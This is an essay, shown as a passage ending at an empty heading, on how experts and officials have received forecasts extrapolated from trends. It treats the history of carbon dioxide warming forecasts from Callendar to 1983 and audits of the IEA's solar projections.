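# How scientists and policymakers have received forecasts extrapolated from technological and physical trends

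## What a trend extrapolation is, and what it means to accept one

A trend extrapolation is a forecast that continues a measured series forward, usually at a constant rate of growth or decline. For example, a forecaster might plot the price of solar panels or the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, see a steady pattern, and extend it past the last data point. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) lists extrapolation as one of four families of technology forecasting, alongside expert judgement, models, and scenarios. The premise of extrapolation is that the future is a logical extension of the past. The report's standard example is Moore's law, which uses the historical rate of improvement in computer processing to predict progress over the next few years.

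A common claim is that scientists and officials accept these forecasts too slowly. An essay from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, makes a strong version of this claim, calling it "a matter of record" that journalists and social commentators using simple extrapolations have in many cases out-predicted very skilled scientists and engineers. The essay doesn't count the cases where the scientists did better, so the claim is hard to judge.

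### The arithmetic

Many of the trends in dispute grow by a roughly constant percentage each year. This is exponential growth, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. If N₀ is the value today and T is the doubling time, the value after t years is:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

At 7% a year a quantity doubles in about ten years, and at 41% in about two.

Two forecasters can extrapolate the same data and reach very different results. If a quantity has doubled every year and rose from 0.5 to 1 last year, a forecaster who assumes it will keep doubling predicts that it will reach 32 in five years. That is about nine times the 3.5 predicted by a forecaster who assumes it will keep rising by 0.5 a year.

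| Years from now | Doubling yearly | Adding 0.5 yearly | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6 | 91 |

The usual objection to the doubling column is that growth follows an S-curve. As the Hudson essay points out, many quantities grow more or less exponentially for a while, pass a point of inflection and then flatten. After three years the S-curve stands at 7.5 and pure doubling at 8, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. After ten years pure doubling gives eleven times the S-curve's value. A forecast that growth will level off may therefore fit the early data just as well as a forecast that it will continue. Another Hudson Institute text reasonably observes that almost any trend eventually levels out or provokes opposing forces, but this is not much use without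 an estimate of when that will happen.

Forecasters usually draw these series on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 16 to 32. Constant percentage growth becomes a straight line that anyone can extend with a ruler. The scale also makes errors look small. On an axis that spans a factor of a million, a forecast wrong by a factor of two misses by a twentieth of the chart's height.

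The other basic formula puts output in the place of time. An experience curve describes a technology whose unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) credits the pattern to a 1936 study of aeroplane production by Wright, hence its other name, Wright's law. With X for cumulative production and c₀ for the cost when X equals 1:

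cost = c₀ × X^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative output X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If cost falls 20% per doubling, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, reduce the cost to about 11% of its starting value. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) uses "experience curve" for the plot of cost against production and "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that the plot follows this formula. Many researchers use the terms interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because the data may not follow the formula.

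The two formulas often give the same forecast because, as Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) show in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, when cumulative production grows at a constant rate, a constant fall in cost per doubling is also a constant fall per year. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by about 10.6% a year, and nobody can tell from the data which rule is at work. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise production, because a subsidy speeds up the fall in cost under the experience curve but has no effect under the time trend. The case for a subsidy also assumes that production causes the fall in cost, and Lafond and colleagues note that causation may run the other way, since cheaper goods sell more.

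### Rival kinds of forecast

People who distrust an extrapolation often prefer a process-based model, which builds a forecast from the separate causes. For example, *Sea Level Change* (Church, Clark and colleagues, 2013) adds up the expansion of warming seawater, melting glaciers, ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica, and changes in the water stored on land. It is a chapter of an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

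A semi-empirical model fits a simple statistical relation between two measured quantities, here past sea level and past global temperature, and projects it forward. Physical reasoning suggests the form of the relation, and the observations determine its parameters. Unlike a plain extrapolation, the forecast can depart from the past trend if temperature does. Church and colleagues acknowledge that process-based models often contain semi-empirical parts too, for instance to estimate glacier melt.

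A scenario is a projection of what would follow from stated assumptions, without a claim that they will hold. The IPCC (2014) defines baseline scenarios as assuming no new climate policy and says they "are not intended to be predictions of the future". According to a World Bank climate glossary, a projection becomes a prediction once someone calls it "most likely". Scenarios are hard to score because a critic who calls one a failed forecast may be holding the publisher to a claim it never made, but a publisher that can always blame the assumptions can never be wrong. The dispute over the International Energy Agency's solar outlooks is partly about this problem.

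### Four steps of reception

"Accepted" can mean several things. A forecast may pass through four steps:

1. **Noticed.** People who work on the subject read it, cite it or argue with it.
2. **Believed.** They judge that it will probably come true, within its stated error.
3. **Used in official assessments.** A public body builds it into an outlook, a review of the science or a plan.
4. **Acted on.** A government or company does something that it would otherwise not have done.

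A forecast can pass one step and fail the next. Meteorologists discussed Guy Callendar's 1938 paper on carbon dioxide and warming, but most did not believe it. Church and colleagues considered semi-empirical sea-level models in full and reported that the models had passed their tests against the twentieth-century record. They still gave the models' projections low confidence, because scientists did not agree on how reliable the models were. A ministry can print a chart of AI time horizons without changing anything it does. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

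The order isn't strict either. A city may raise its sea wall in response to a forecast that its engineers think has a one-in-ten chance of being right, because a flood would cost so much. Officials may also cite research to justify decisions they have already made, which scholars who study how research is used call symbolic use.

*Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) measured how much research is lost on the way to being applied. It surveyed 1,229 Canadian social scientists about what had become of their last five years' work, dividing the process into six stages. Of the respondents, 868 had passed results on to practitioners, 800 thought practitioners had read and understood them, and 630 had seen their work cited in practitioners' reports. Efforts to adopt the results were reported by 534, an influence on decisions by 460, and an application by 412,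 a third of the total. The largest loss was at the first stage, where 361 researchers had passed nothing on.

The real figures are probably lower, because they rely on researchers' own accounts, only 38% of those surveyed sent back usable answers, and "sometimes" counted as a pass. The survey also covered social science in general, not forecasts specifically. Still, it gives a rough sense of how often research fails to reach policy. A trend forecast that never reached policy has to be compared with other research before anyone can say that people were prejudiced against trends.

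The National Research Council committee held that a forecast succeeds if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have been without it. By that standard, a somewhat wrong forecast that prompted sensible precautions did more good than a correct one that everyone ignored.

### Too slowly, compared with what?

Scientists and policymakers who were slow to accept a forecast were at fault only if the evidence then available justified accepting it sooner. A forecast can come true even if its critics had good reason to doubt it at the time. Slow acceptance can have three distinct explanations.

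**Evidence quality.** The data series may have been too short, too noisy or too poorly measured to support the forecast. For the simplest constant-rate trend, Lafond and colleagues give the expected squared error as K² × (τ + τ²/m), where K measures how much the yearly change (in logarithms) varies, m is the number of past yearly changes and τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks. With five past changes and a 20-year forecast, the error is 100K², and four-fifths of it comes from estimating the true rate from so few changes. With forty past changes, it drops to 30K². The formula assumes that the underlying rate never shifts, and the National Research Council committee warns that extrapolation gets harder when the forces behind a trend change substantially.

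The choice of starting point can matter as much as the noise. The Hudson essay describes a hypothetical country that grew at 2% a year for a long time and at 6% for the last ten years. Over the next twenty years, the long record implies growth of about 50%, while the recent one implies more than a tripling. Choosing between them requires a judgment about why growth sped up, which can't be made from the series alone.

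Official bodies have mandates, procedures and deadlines that may lead them to exclude a forecast their own staff find convincing. An agency whose job is to show the effect of present policies will publish that, even if nobody there expects those policies to stay the same. Landry and colleagues found some support for the general idea. How receptive users were helped explain whether research advanced at five of the six stages of use, whereas the choice of quantitative or qualitative methods mattered only at the first.

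Researchers in different fields accept different reasons for believing something. The Hudson essay borrows a distinction from the stock market between "chartists", who predict future prices from the pattern of past ones, and "basics", who study the companies behind the prices. A physicist trained to ask for a mechanism may reject a curve that an economist would readily use. The essay also suggests that experts find it especially hard to accept that an unknown innovation will arrive on schedule, because if they knew how people would do something in the future, they would do it that way now.

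These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations. If reception depends on the quality of the evidence, forecasts should be better received as the data series gets longer, and weak forecasts should be poorly received everywhere. If institutions matter, two bodies with the same data and similar experts should treat the same forecast differently. If habits matter, different fields should disagree about the same chart.

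### The selection problem

The best-known stories of neglected forecasts are a biased sample. People remember a neglected forecast that came true and forget one that failed.

| | Came true | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Accepted** | Unremarkable, seldom retold | Remembered as a blunder |
| **Neglected** | Remembered as a missed warning | Forgotten |

Suppose experts ignore 100 forecasts, of which 10 come true and 90 fail. If later writers recall eight of the successes and two of the failures, the remembered record shows that ignored forecasts were right 80% of the time. The true figure is 10%, and the experts did well to ignore them. (The numbers are invented, but nothing in the remembered cases would give the error away.)

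Similarly, most scientists can name a discovery that the world overlooked, usually Mendel's work on heredity. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (2004), Glänzel and Garfield examined citation records and found that such cases are rare and that researchers cite nearly all significant work soon after publication. This is decent evidence against the idea that scientists generally neglect important discoveries. But citations measure only the first step of reception, and work that nobody ever rediscovered would not show up as delayed.

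A spectacular success is also weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than it seems. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Because extreme events are rare, people who weigh all the information seldom predict them, while people who rely on intuition predict them often and are occasionally right. The evidence is a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that, in three years of those forecasts on interest rates and inflation, the experts who had a big win against the consensus were the worst over the long run. The result may not fully apply to trend extrapolators, who follow a rule rather than intuition. But a long exponential extrapolation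 is often an extreme prediction, and one famous success is weak support for the method.

Selection biases some kinds of evidence much more than others. Historical cases can show who read a forecast, what they objected to and whether the objection was reasonable at the time. They can't show how common such a response was, because historians pick cases that turned out to matter. Including forecasts that people believed but that failed reduces this bias somewhat, though the sample is still small.

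Audits of official outlooks do better in this respect, because agencies publish on a schedule and an auditor can check every edition. But auditors tend to examine an outlook after it has visibly gone wrong, and a finding about one agency and one technology may not apply to others. Studies of scientific assessments can use a panel's written reasons to show why it rejected a forecast, but if the forecast runs to 2100, they can't yet show whether the panel was right.

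Backtests, which apply a forecasting method to past data and compare its forecasts with what followed, come closest to counting failures along with successes. Lafond and colleagues did this for 51 products and technologies, fitting the trend to five yearly changes at a time and forecasting every later year on record. Their test assumed that future production was known in advance, which it never is for a real forecaster, and such datasets tend to favour technologies that lasted long enough to leave records. Backtests can show that a method deserved more trust, but not whether people withheld that trust.

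Experiments avoid the problem of famous cases because the researcher picks the curve and randomly assigns people to see it in different forms. But they can't reproduce an expert panel with months to deliberate. Surveys and forecasting tournaments offer the best protection against hindsight because they record what people believed before the outcome was known. However, researchers can seldom learn from a stated probability why someone chose it, and can never learn from it what an institution went on to do. The AI record is unusually well documented, but many of its forecasts are for dates that have not arrived, and people disproportionately share the ones that have just come true.

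## Historical record: carbon dioxide and warming, 1938 to 1983

Carbon dioxide makes up only a few parts in ten thousand of the air, but it absorbs some of the heat that the Earth's surface gives off, which helps keep the planet warm. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount would warm the Earth by 5–6 °C. He wasn't worried about this warming. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), he expected the doubling to take about three thousand years at the rate people were then burning fuel, and he was mainly interested in the ice ages.

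Most specialists soon decided that the effect was negligible. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström concluded that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the radiation the gas could, so adding more would make little difference. In 1929 Sir George Simpson, a leading British meteorologist, called this view "now generally accepted". In *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change*, Fleming lists Simpson's three reasons: carbon dioxide absorbs in too narrow a band of wavelengths to matter, the existing gas already has its full effect, and water vapour absorbs at the same wavelengths.

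### Callendar's forecast

Guy Callendar was a British steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time. In February 1938 he read a paper to the Royal Meteorological Society arguing that people were already warming the planet.

Robert Charlson, an atmospheric scientist who reviewed Fleming's biography *The Callendar Effect* for *Nature*, says that Callendar concluded from measurements made at Kew, near London, between 1898 and 1900 that the air over the North Atlantic then held about 274 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. Callendar's figure for 1936 was 290 ppm, about 6% higher. He estimated that people had released some 150 billion tonnes of the gas over the previous half-century and that three-quarters of it had stayed in the air.

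Callendar then averaged the records of 147 weather stations by hand and found that the land between 60°S and 60°N had warmed by about 0.3 °C since 1880. *On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) reports that the observed trend was 0.06 °C per decade and that Callendar calculated the extra carbon dioxide should have caused about 0.03 °C of it. He therefore attributed roughly half the warming to burning fuel. *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change the climate* (Perkowitz, 2021) gives the share as two-thirds, based on an observed trend of 0.05 °C per decade.

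Callendar expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to reach 314–317 ppm in 2000, 346–358 in 2100 and 373–396 in 2200. He calculated that doubling it would warm the Earth by 2 °C, but he thought a doubling was very far off. Anderson, Hawkins and Jones (2016), in *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming*, put his forecast of warming by the end of the twentieth century at 0.16 °C, compared with about 0.6 °C observed. Callendar welcomed the warming because he expected it to help northern farmers and delay the return of the glaciers.

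This was a physical calculation. Simply extrapolating the observed warming of 0.06 °C per decade would have given a more accurate forecast, 0.6 °C over a century. But that accuracy would have been luck, because natural causes probably produced much of the early warming, and the trend then stalled for about thirty years before resuming at a faster rate.

### The objections

The Society's journal printed the discussion along with the paper, and most of the speakers were sceptical.

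Some doubted Callendar's carbon dioxide figures. J. H. Coste pointed out that the accepted value at the turn of the century had been about 0.04% of the air, not the 0.029% that Callendar cited. If 0.04% was right, there had been no rise to explain. The objection was fair, since nineteenth-century observers had seen the level rise near a flock of sheep and fall in London on a bank holiday, and Charlson notes that the Kew measurements were taken close to a source of the gas. Callendar had to choose which old measurements to trust, and a sceptic could reasonably wonder whether he had chosen the ones that supported his argument.

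Others attacked the radiation physics, where Simpson's old argument about water vapour was still the standard view. Callendar replied that the laboratory measurements behind it were badly incomplete. He also understood that extra gas would matter even if absorption near the ground were total, because the planet loses its heat to space from the thin upper atmosphere, which contains very little water vapour. He was right, but the instruments of the time showed the absorption of the two gases as broad overlapping bands, so the available data supported his critics. In 1951 the American Meteorological Society's *Compendium of Meteorology* still gave the water vapour argument as the reason the theory had been abandoned.

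A better objection was that Callendar had considered only radiation. Rising warm air also carries heat upwards, and a warmer, damper atmosphere might form more clouds, which reflect sunlight. Callendar admitted that the real change would depend on clouds and other processes that nobody could yet calculate. Greenhouse calculations left out the movement of warm air for another 25 years.

One discussant asked Callendar for more detail on how carbon moves between the air, the sea and living things. The question mattered because the oceans hold about fifty times as much carbon as the air, and if they quickly absorbed the added carbon dioxide, there would be no warming to forecast. Callendar answered that his notes on the subject were eight times as long as the rest of the paper, so he had no room to publish them. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011) remark in *The Sky is Rising!* that he might have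 done better to cut something else.

Simpson dismissed the link between rising carbon dioxide and rising temperature as "rather a coincidence". He was closer to the truth on this point than Callendar. The American Institute of Physics attributes the warming up to 1940 mainly to some natural cycle, and Archer and Pierrehumbert write that human influence emerged above natural variability in the 1970s. Hawkins and Jones give Callendar a little more credit, because they think the warming probably had several causes, including natural fluctuation, recovery from volcanic cooling, the sun and human activity.

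Simpson also questioned Callendar's standing, saying that a non-expert could not properly appreciate how the circulation of the atmosphere affects the absorption of radiation. Perkowitz only paraphrases the remark, so its exact tone is hard to judge. It was condescending, but it also contained much the same physical point as the valid objection about rising air. Callendar thought that pride played a part in his theory's unpopularity. According to an article in *Nautilus*, he listed the reasons for that unpopularity in 1960 and put last, "They did not think of it themselves!"

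The specialists who doubted Callendar, an amateur, also doubted the physicist Gilbert Plass. In 1956 Plass repeated the radiation calculation with better data and a digital computer, and found that doubling carbon dioxide would bring 3–4 °C of warming. One authority responded that his figures would almost certainly need "many strong revisions". Plass had persuaded specialists that the water vapour argument was wrong, but they still didn't trust his number because he had ignored clouds, an objection they had also made to Callendar. Callendar's amateur status may have made his critics ruder, but it probably didn't change many of their verdicts.

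Meteorologists knew of Callendar's forecast but did not believe it. *Nautilus* says that hardly anyone cited his 1938 paper during his lifetime, but the American Institute of Physics finds that climatology textbooks of the 1940s and 1950s routinely mentioned his work.

### How his figures have held up

Hawkins and Jones compared Callendar's 1938 temperature series with a modern one, CRUTEM4, restricted to the same latitudes. Callendar used 147 stations, while CRUTEM4 uses more than 200 in 1880 and more than 2,000 by 1935, yet the year-to-year correlation between the two series is 0.81. For the larger series that Callendar published in 1961, the correlation is 0.92. The 1938 series varies less from year to year than CRUTEM4, although a series with fewer stations would be expected to vary more, and Hawkins and Jones can't explain why. Callendar had claimed that a moderate number of reliable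 stations was enough to measure very large areas. Later work supports this claim, finding that about 50 well-spaced sites can give a reliable annual average.

The warming Callendar reported was real, and his carbon dioxide figures were close to the values researchers later obtained from air trapped in ice. This doesn't mean his critics should have believed him. They didn't have the evidence that later confirmed his figures, and even a correct temperature record doesn't show what caused the warming.

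Anderson and colleagues went further and tested his physics. They fitted a formula to the curve in his paper that relates temperature to carbon dioxide:

ΔT = 2.28 × ln(C/100) − 2.50

C is the concentration in ppm and ΔT is the change in temperature in °C. Doubling C adds 2.28 × ln 2, or about 1.6 °C. They then applied the formula to the twentieth-century record of greenhouse gases and aerosols (fine particles, many of which cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight). It gave 0.52 °C of warming, compared with the observed 0.6 °C.

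This is impressive for a model worked out by hand, but it tests the equations, not the forecast, because nobody in 1938 could have supplied those inputs. Anderson and colleagues say that Callendar's model allowed for the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which amplifies warming, but Archer and Pierrehumbert say that it did not.

Callendar's largest error was to assume that people would emit carbon dioxide at a constant rate, when emissions grew roughly exponentially. The atmosphere held 315 ppm of carbon dioxide in 1958, so the level he expected in 2000 arrived about forty years early. By the early 2020s it held 421 ppm, more than he had forecast for 2200.

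### What Keeling's measurements settled

Research in the 1950s refuted two of the old objections. One was the water vapour argument. Improved spectroscopy showed that the broad absorption bands were clusters of narrow lines with gaps between them, and that the lines of carbon dioxide and water vapour mostly did not coincide.

The objection that the oceans would absorb the extra carbon dioxide took longer to answer. Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, used radioactive carbon to estimate that surface water takes up a typical molecule of the gas within about ten years. This seemed fast enough to prevent a build-up in the air. But Revelle realised that the chemistry of seawater pushes much of the gas back out, so the surface layer can retain only about a tenth of what a simple calculation suggests. He gave the point little prominence in their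 1957 paper, and few readers understood it. Even Callendar, who cited the paper in 1958, admitted that he didn't see why the oceans were failing to absorb more. Two Swedish meteorologists, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, explained the reason clearly in 1959.

Bolin and Eriksson also changed the assumption about emissions, and the forecast looked very different as a result.

| Forecast | Assumed emissions | Result |
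| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrhenius, 1896 | Constant | Carbon dioxide doubles in about 3,000 years |
| Callendar, 1938 | Constant | 314–317 ppm in 2000 |
| Plass, 1956 | Constant | Warming of 1.1 °C per century |
| Revelle and Suess, 1957 | Constant | Carbon dioxide levels off after a few centuries, at most 40% higher |
| Bolin and Eriksson, 1959 | Growing exponentially | Carbon dioxide up about 25% by 2000 |

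For sixty years, the scientists who took warming most seriously assumed that industry would stop growing, which made the problem look remote. Revelle mentioned that warming might become significant within decades if fuel use kept rising exponentially, but he didn't base his main calculation on that growth. Until 1959 hardly anyone had offered scientists an exponential forecast, so for the most part they weren't rejecting one.

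All of this still rested on poor measurements of carbon dioxide in the air. Readings from a Scandinavian network of 15 stations had differed by as much as a factor of two from place to place, and a leading authority called it "almost hopeless" to get reliable estimates that way. Charles David Keeling, whom Revelle and Suess hired, thought he could remove the noise. He used a much more precise infrared instrument and measured far from factories and forests, in Antarctica and, from 1958, on the Mauna Loa volcano in Hawaii. In 1960, with only two full years of Antarctic data, he reported that the level was rising at about the rate expected if the oceans were not absorbing most of the emissions.

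Keeling needed only two years of data to show that atmospheric carbon dioxide was rising, because he had made the noise in his measurements so small. Each further year of data made the rise harder to dispute.

The Keeling curve established that atmospheric carbon dioxide was rising and that nature was not absorbing all of the excess. It did not show how much warming would follow or how much fuel people would burn. It also did not show where the absorbed carbon dioxide was going, which scientists were still debating in the 1970s.

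Meanwhile, Northern Hemisphere temperatures had been falling since the 1940s, and many scientists thought that smoke and sulphate particles might cool the planet faster than carbon dioxide warmed it. Hawkins, on his blog Climate Lab Book, attributes the pause in warming largely to such particles and says that it helped sustain doubts about carbon dioxide. In 1970 the climatologist Helmut Landsberg estimated that, at worst, carbon dioxide rising at the rate at the time might warm the planet by 2 °C over 400 years, which he said "can hardly be called cataclysmic". Two years later J. S. Sawyer correctly forecast in *Nature* that the world would warm by 0.6 °C by 2000, but he too saw no cause for immediate alarm.

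### Use in official reports

Official bodies took up the forecast well before most scientists were worried about it. In 1965 the US President's Science Advisory Committee published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report on pollution. In its appendix on carbon dioxide, Revelle, Keeling and three co-authors warned that by 2000 the increase in the gas might be enough to cause "measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate".

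The forecast in the appendix circulated widely without affecting how much fuel people burned. The appendix recommended better measurements and research on deliberately cooling the planet, for example by scattering reflective particles over the sea, but it didn't propose burning less fuel.

By 1979 computer models of the climate had become a serious alternative to hand calculation, and the White House wanted to know whether to trust them. The National Academy of Sciences assembled nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney. They compared results from two modelling groups, led by Syukuro Manabe and James Hansen, and looked for any overlooked process that might make the warming negligible, but found none. In their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, they estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3 °C, with a probable error of 1.5 °C either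 way. They added that the oceans could delay the warming by decades.

The Charney group's range of 1.5–4.5 °C includes Callendar's 2 °C and Plass's 3–4 °C, but not Arrhenius's 5–6 °C. The group addressed a question about physics and made no recommendation about fuel, but the foreword to its report warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late.

Congress had meanwhile asked the Academy for a broader study, which appeared in 1983 as *Changing Climate*. William Nierenberg, a physicist and the director of Scripps, chaired the committee. Its members included Revelle and the climate modeller Joseph Smagorinsky, who had both worked on the 1965 appendix, and two economists, William Nordhaus and Thomas Schelling. The committee kept Charney's range but summed up its position as "caution, not panic". It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify moving away from fossil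 fuels, and that the next few years would be better spent on research.

This advice depended on economics as well as physics. Nordhaus and his colleague Gary Yohe assigned probabilities to many possible paths of population, energy use and technology. They found that the date when carbon dioxide would double was very uncertain, but most likely in the second half of the twenty-first century. If so, a government could learn a lot by waiting ten years, with little loss. Schelling argued that people had often moved between very different climates and that later, richer generations would find it easier to adapt. Cutting emissions, by contrast, would cost money immediately and require many countries to cooperate.

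People could accept Keeling's data and every number in Charney's report and still disagree about this argument. Reaching the opposite conclusion requires a different judgement about delay: that warming already under way can't be reversed, that power stations last for decades, or that a small chance of severe damage should count for a lot.

### The historians' dispute

Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell attacked the 1983 report in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008). They argue that its chapters on natural science described a serious problem, that its chapters on economics played the problem down, and that the opening synthesis, which officials would read, followed the economists. In their account, Nierenberg, who was sympathetic to the Reagan administration, presented the problem as uncertain and as something people could adapt to, even though scientists were beginning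 to agree about it.

Nicolas Nierenberg, the chairman's son, and Walter and Victoria Tschinkel replied in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (2010). They use the committee's records to argue that the synthesis expressed the members' shared view and had their approval, and that the chairman did not impose it. They also point out that earlier Academy panels had not called for cuts in fuel use either, so the chairman had no agreed programme of action to undermine.

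The reply is strong on procedure, since Revelle and Smagorinsky knew the subject as well as anyone and signed the report. It's weaker on emphasis, because committee members often sign a summary that they would have written differently. Oreskes and her colleagues are right that the order and framing of a report can matter as much as its numbers. But their case for political distortion assumes that the committee's scientists wanted earlier action, and in 1983 many scientists who expected substantial warming still thought that research should come first. The advice suited the administration, but that doesn't show that the administration caused it. On balance, the evidence suggests a real consensus for waiting, for which the economists supplied the best arguments.

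### What one case can show about causes

The order of events fits fairly well with the explanation that opinion depended on the quality of the evidence. Opinion shifted after the new spectroscopy, the work on ocean chemistry and Keeling's measurements, each of which answered an objection critics had already raised.

Scientists' habit of reading mainly within their own fields also delayed progress. Arrhenius answered Ångström's objection in a long paper that other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood. In 1931 E. O. Hulburt, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by about 4 °C. He published in the *Physical Review*, which few meteorologists read, and the water vapour argument lasted another twenty years.

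Institutions partly determined when the evidence arrived. The American Institute of Physics traces the new spectroscopy to weapons researchers, who needed to know how infrared radiation passes through air. Plass did his calculation as a diversion from his work for weapons engineers. Keeling's Antarctic station closed for lack of money, and the Mauna Loa record has a short gap. If the funding had gone elsewhere, scientists might have had sound reasons to doubt the forecast for another decade, and a historian who looked only at those reasons would have attributed the whole delay in accepting it to poor evidence.

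The 1979 and 1983 reports came from the same academy and used the same range of warming, but only the 1983 committee advised against early action. This difference is hard to attribute to institutional effects because the committees had different tasks. Charney's group, which wrote the 1979 report, might have given similar advice if anyone had asked for it.

One case can't show how much each of these causes contributed, and people retell this one because the warming came. But it can refute general claims. Prejudice against outsiders was not the main reason experts doubted Callendar, since several of their objections were sound and they raised one of them against Plass too. Acceptance by an official body also doesn't reliably lead to action, since by 1983 the forecast had been in government reports for eighteen years and the Academy still advised waiting.

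## Audits of official outlooks: solar power at the International Energy Agency

Industrialised countries set up the Paris-based International Energy Agency (IEA) after the oil crisis of 1973–74 to coordinate their energy policies. Since 1977 it has published the *World Energy Outlook*, now a yearly report on energy statistics and possible futures. An auditor can compare the solar power projected in each edition with the amount later built.

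The audits measure solar power by capacity and generation. Capacity, in gigawatts (GW), is the most power a set of panels can produce at one moment. Generation, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the energy they produce over a year.

### What the auditors found

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the best-known comparison. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017), he took data from the agency's World Energy Outlook (WEO) for 13 of the previous 16 years and plotted each projection of yearly solar installations against the real figures. Real installations rise steeply on the graph, while each projection stays roughly level from the point where it starts. Hoekstra concluded that every time since 2002 "the WEO has assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract". He updated the graph after the 2018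 edition and commented, "Do these guys ever learn?", as quoted in pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

*Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (Lopez and colleagues, 2025), from LUT University in Finland, is the most complete audit, covering every outlook from 1993 to 2022. It separates "outlook" scenarios, which follow current policy, from "normative" ones, which set out how to reach a goal such as that of the Paris Agreement on climate. In a pv magazine column summarising the results, Lopez and two co-authors wrote that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those for renewable electricity, above all solar, were far too low.

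The LUT researchers want the world to run entirely on renewable energy, so a review by someone with different views is useful. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, examines the same data. Pielke objects to the idea that the world should aim for flat energy demand, but he agrees with the LUT researchers about the numbers. The outlook scenarios tracked total demand closely. The 2006–2008 editions projected a massive increase in coal power, but the IEA had substantially reduced that projection by 2010. Actual solar additions far exceeded the projections in the normative scenarios, while actual nuclear generation has fallen short of them since 2010.

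The agency's success with total demand and its failure with solar may have the same cause. Pielke describes the growth of world energy demand as almost linear, and a forecaster who adds a similar amount each year will do well with a linear series but badly with a quantity that doubles every two or three years. Solar was also so small that a huge error in forecasting it barely affected the total. In 2014 it supplied about 0.22% of the world's primary energy (energy before conversion into electricity or fuel), according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015).

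Energy Monitor, a trade news site, reported in October 2020 on a third audit, by Sven Teske of the University of Technology Sydney. Teske examined the outlooks back to 2000 and found the IEA too optimistic about fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture, and too pessimistic about wind and solar. A claim quoted from his draft, that installations in 2007 alone equalled the 18 GW of total solar capacity projected in the 2002 outlook, looks wrong. All the world's panels together generated only 20 TWh in 2009, which takes roughly 18 GW of capacity at the output per panel of recent years. The world therefore reached the projected total around 2009, seven years after the projection. That is still a large error for a long-range outlook, but a smaller one than the quotation suggests.

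### How the error repeats

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the American energy researcher Koomey describes a pattern shared by the lines on Hoekstra's graph. Each year installations grow quickly and the IEA raises its starting point to match, but it still projects that installations will stay near the new level. Koomey finds it odd that exponential growth should always give way to zero growth in the year of publication.

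In 2014 the world installed 130 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds. The main scenario in the IEA's 2015 edition projected 144 GW a year through to 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth* (2015). The IEA had raised the latest figure by 11% and then assumed almost no further growth for 25 years. In 2025 the world added 800 GW, more than five times the projected amount.

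ScienceAlert reports that in early 2016 the IEA projected solar additions of 50 GW a year, with growth levelling out from 2017 and then declining. The world had about 305 GW of solar by early 2017, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*. Nine more years at 50 GW a year would have brought the total to 755 GW at the end of 2025. The actual total was about 2,800 GW, according to IEA data reported in PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026).

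Yearly updates therefore didn't fix the problem. The IEA corrected the starting level in every edition but kept assuming constant yearly additions, which caused the error. That assumption is a trend extrapolation, just as constant percentage growth is, so the two sides of the dispute disagree about which trend to extrapolate.

| Edition and scenario | Starting point | Projection | Outcome so far |
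| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011, New Policies | 20 TWh of solar in 2009 | 740 TWh in 2035 | About 2,800 TWh in 2025 |
| 2015, New Policies | 130 GW of renewables added in 2014 | 144 GW a year to 2040 | 800 GW in 2025 |
| 2022, Net Zero by 2050 | | Solar additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2025, Current Policies | About 540 GW of solar added in 2024 | 540 GW a year on average to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |

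The 2025 outcomes come from pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), which reports the IEA's own review of the year.

### What exponential extrapolation would have given

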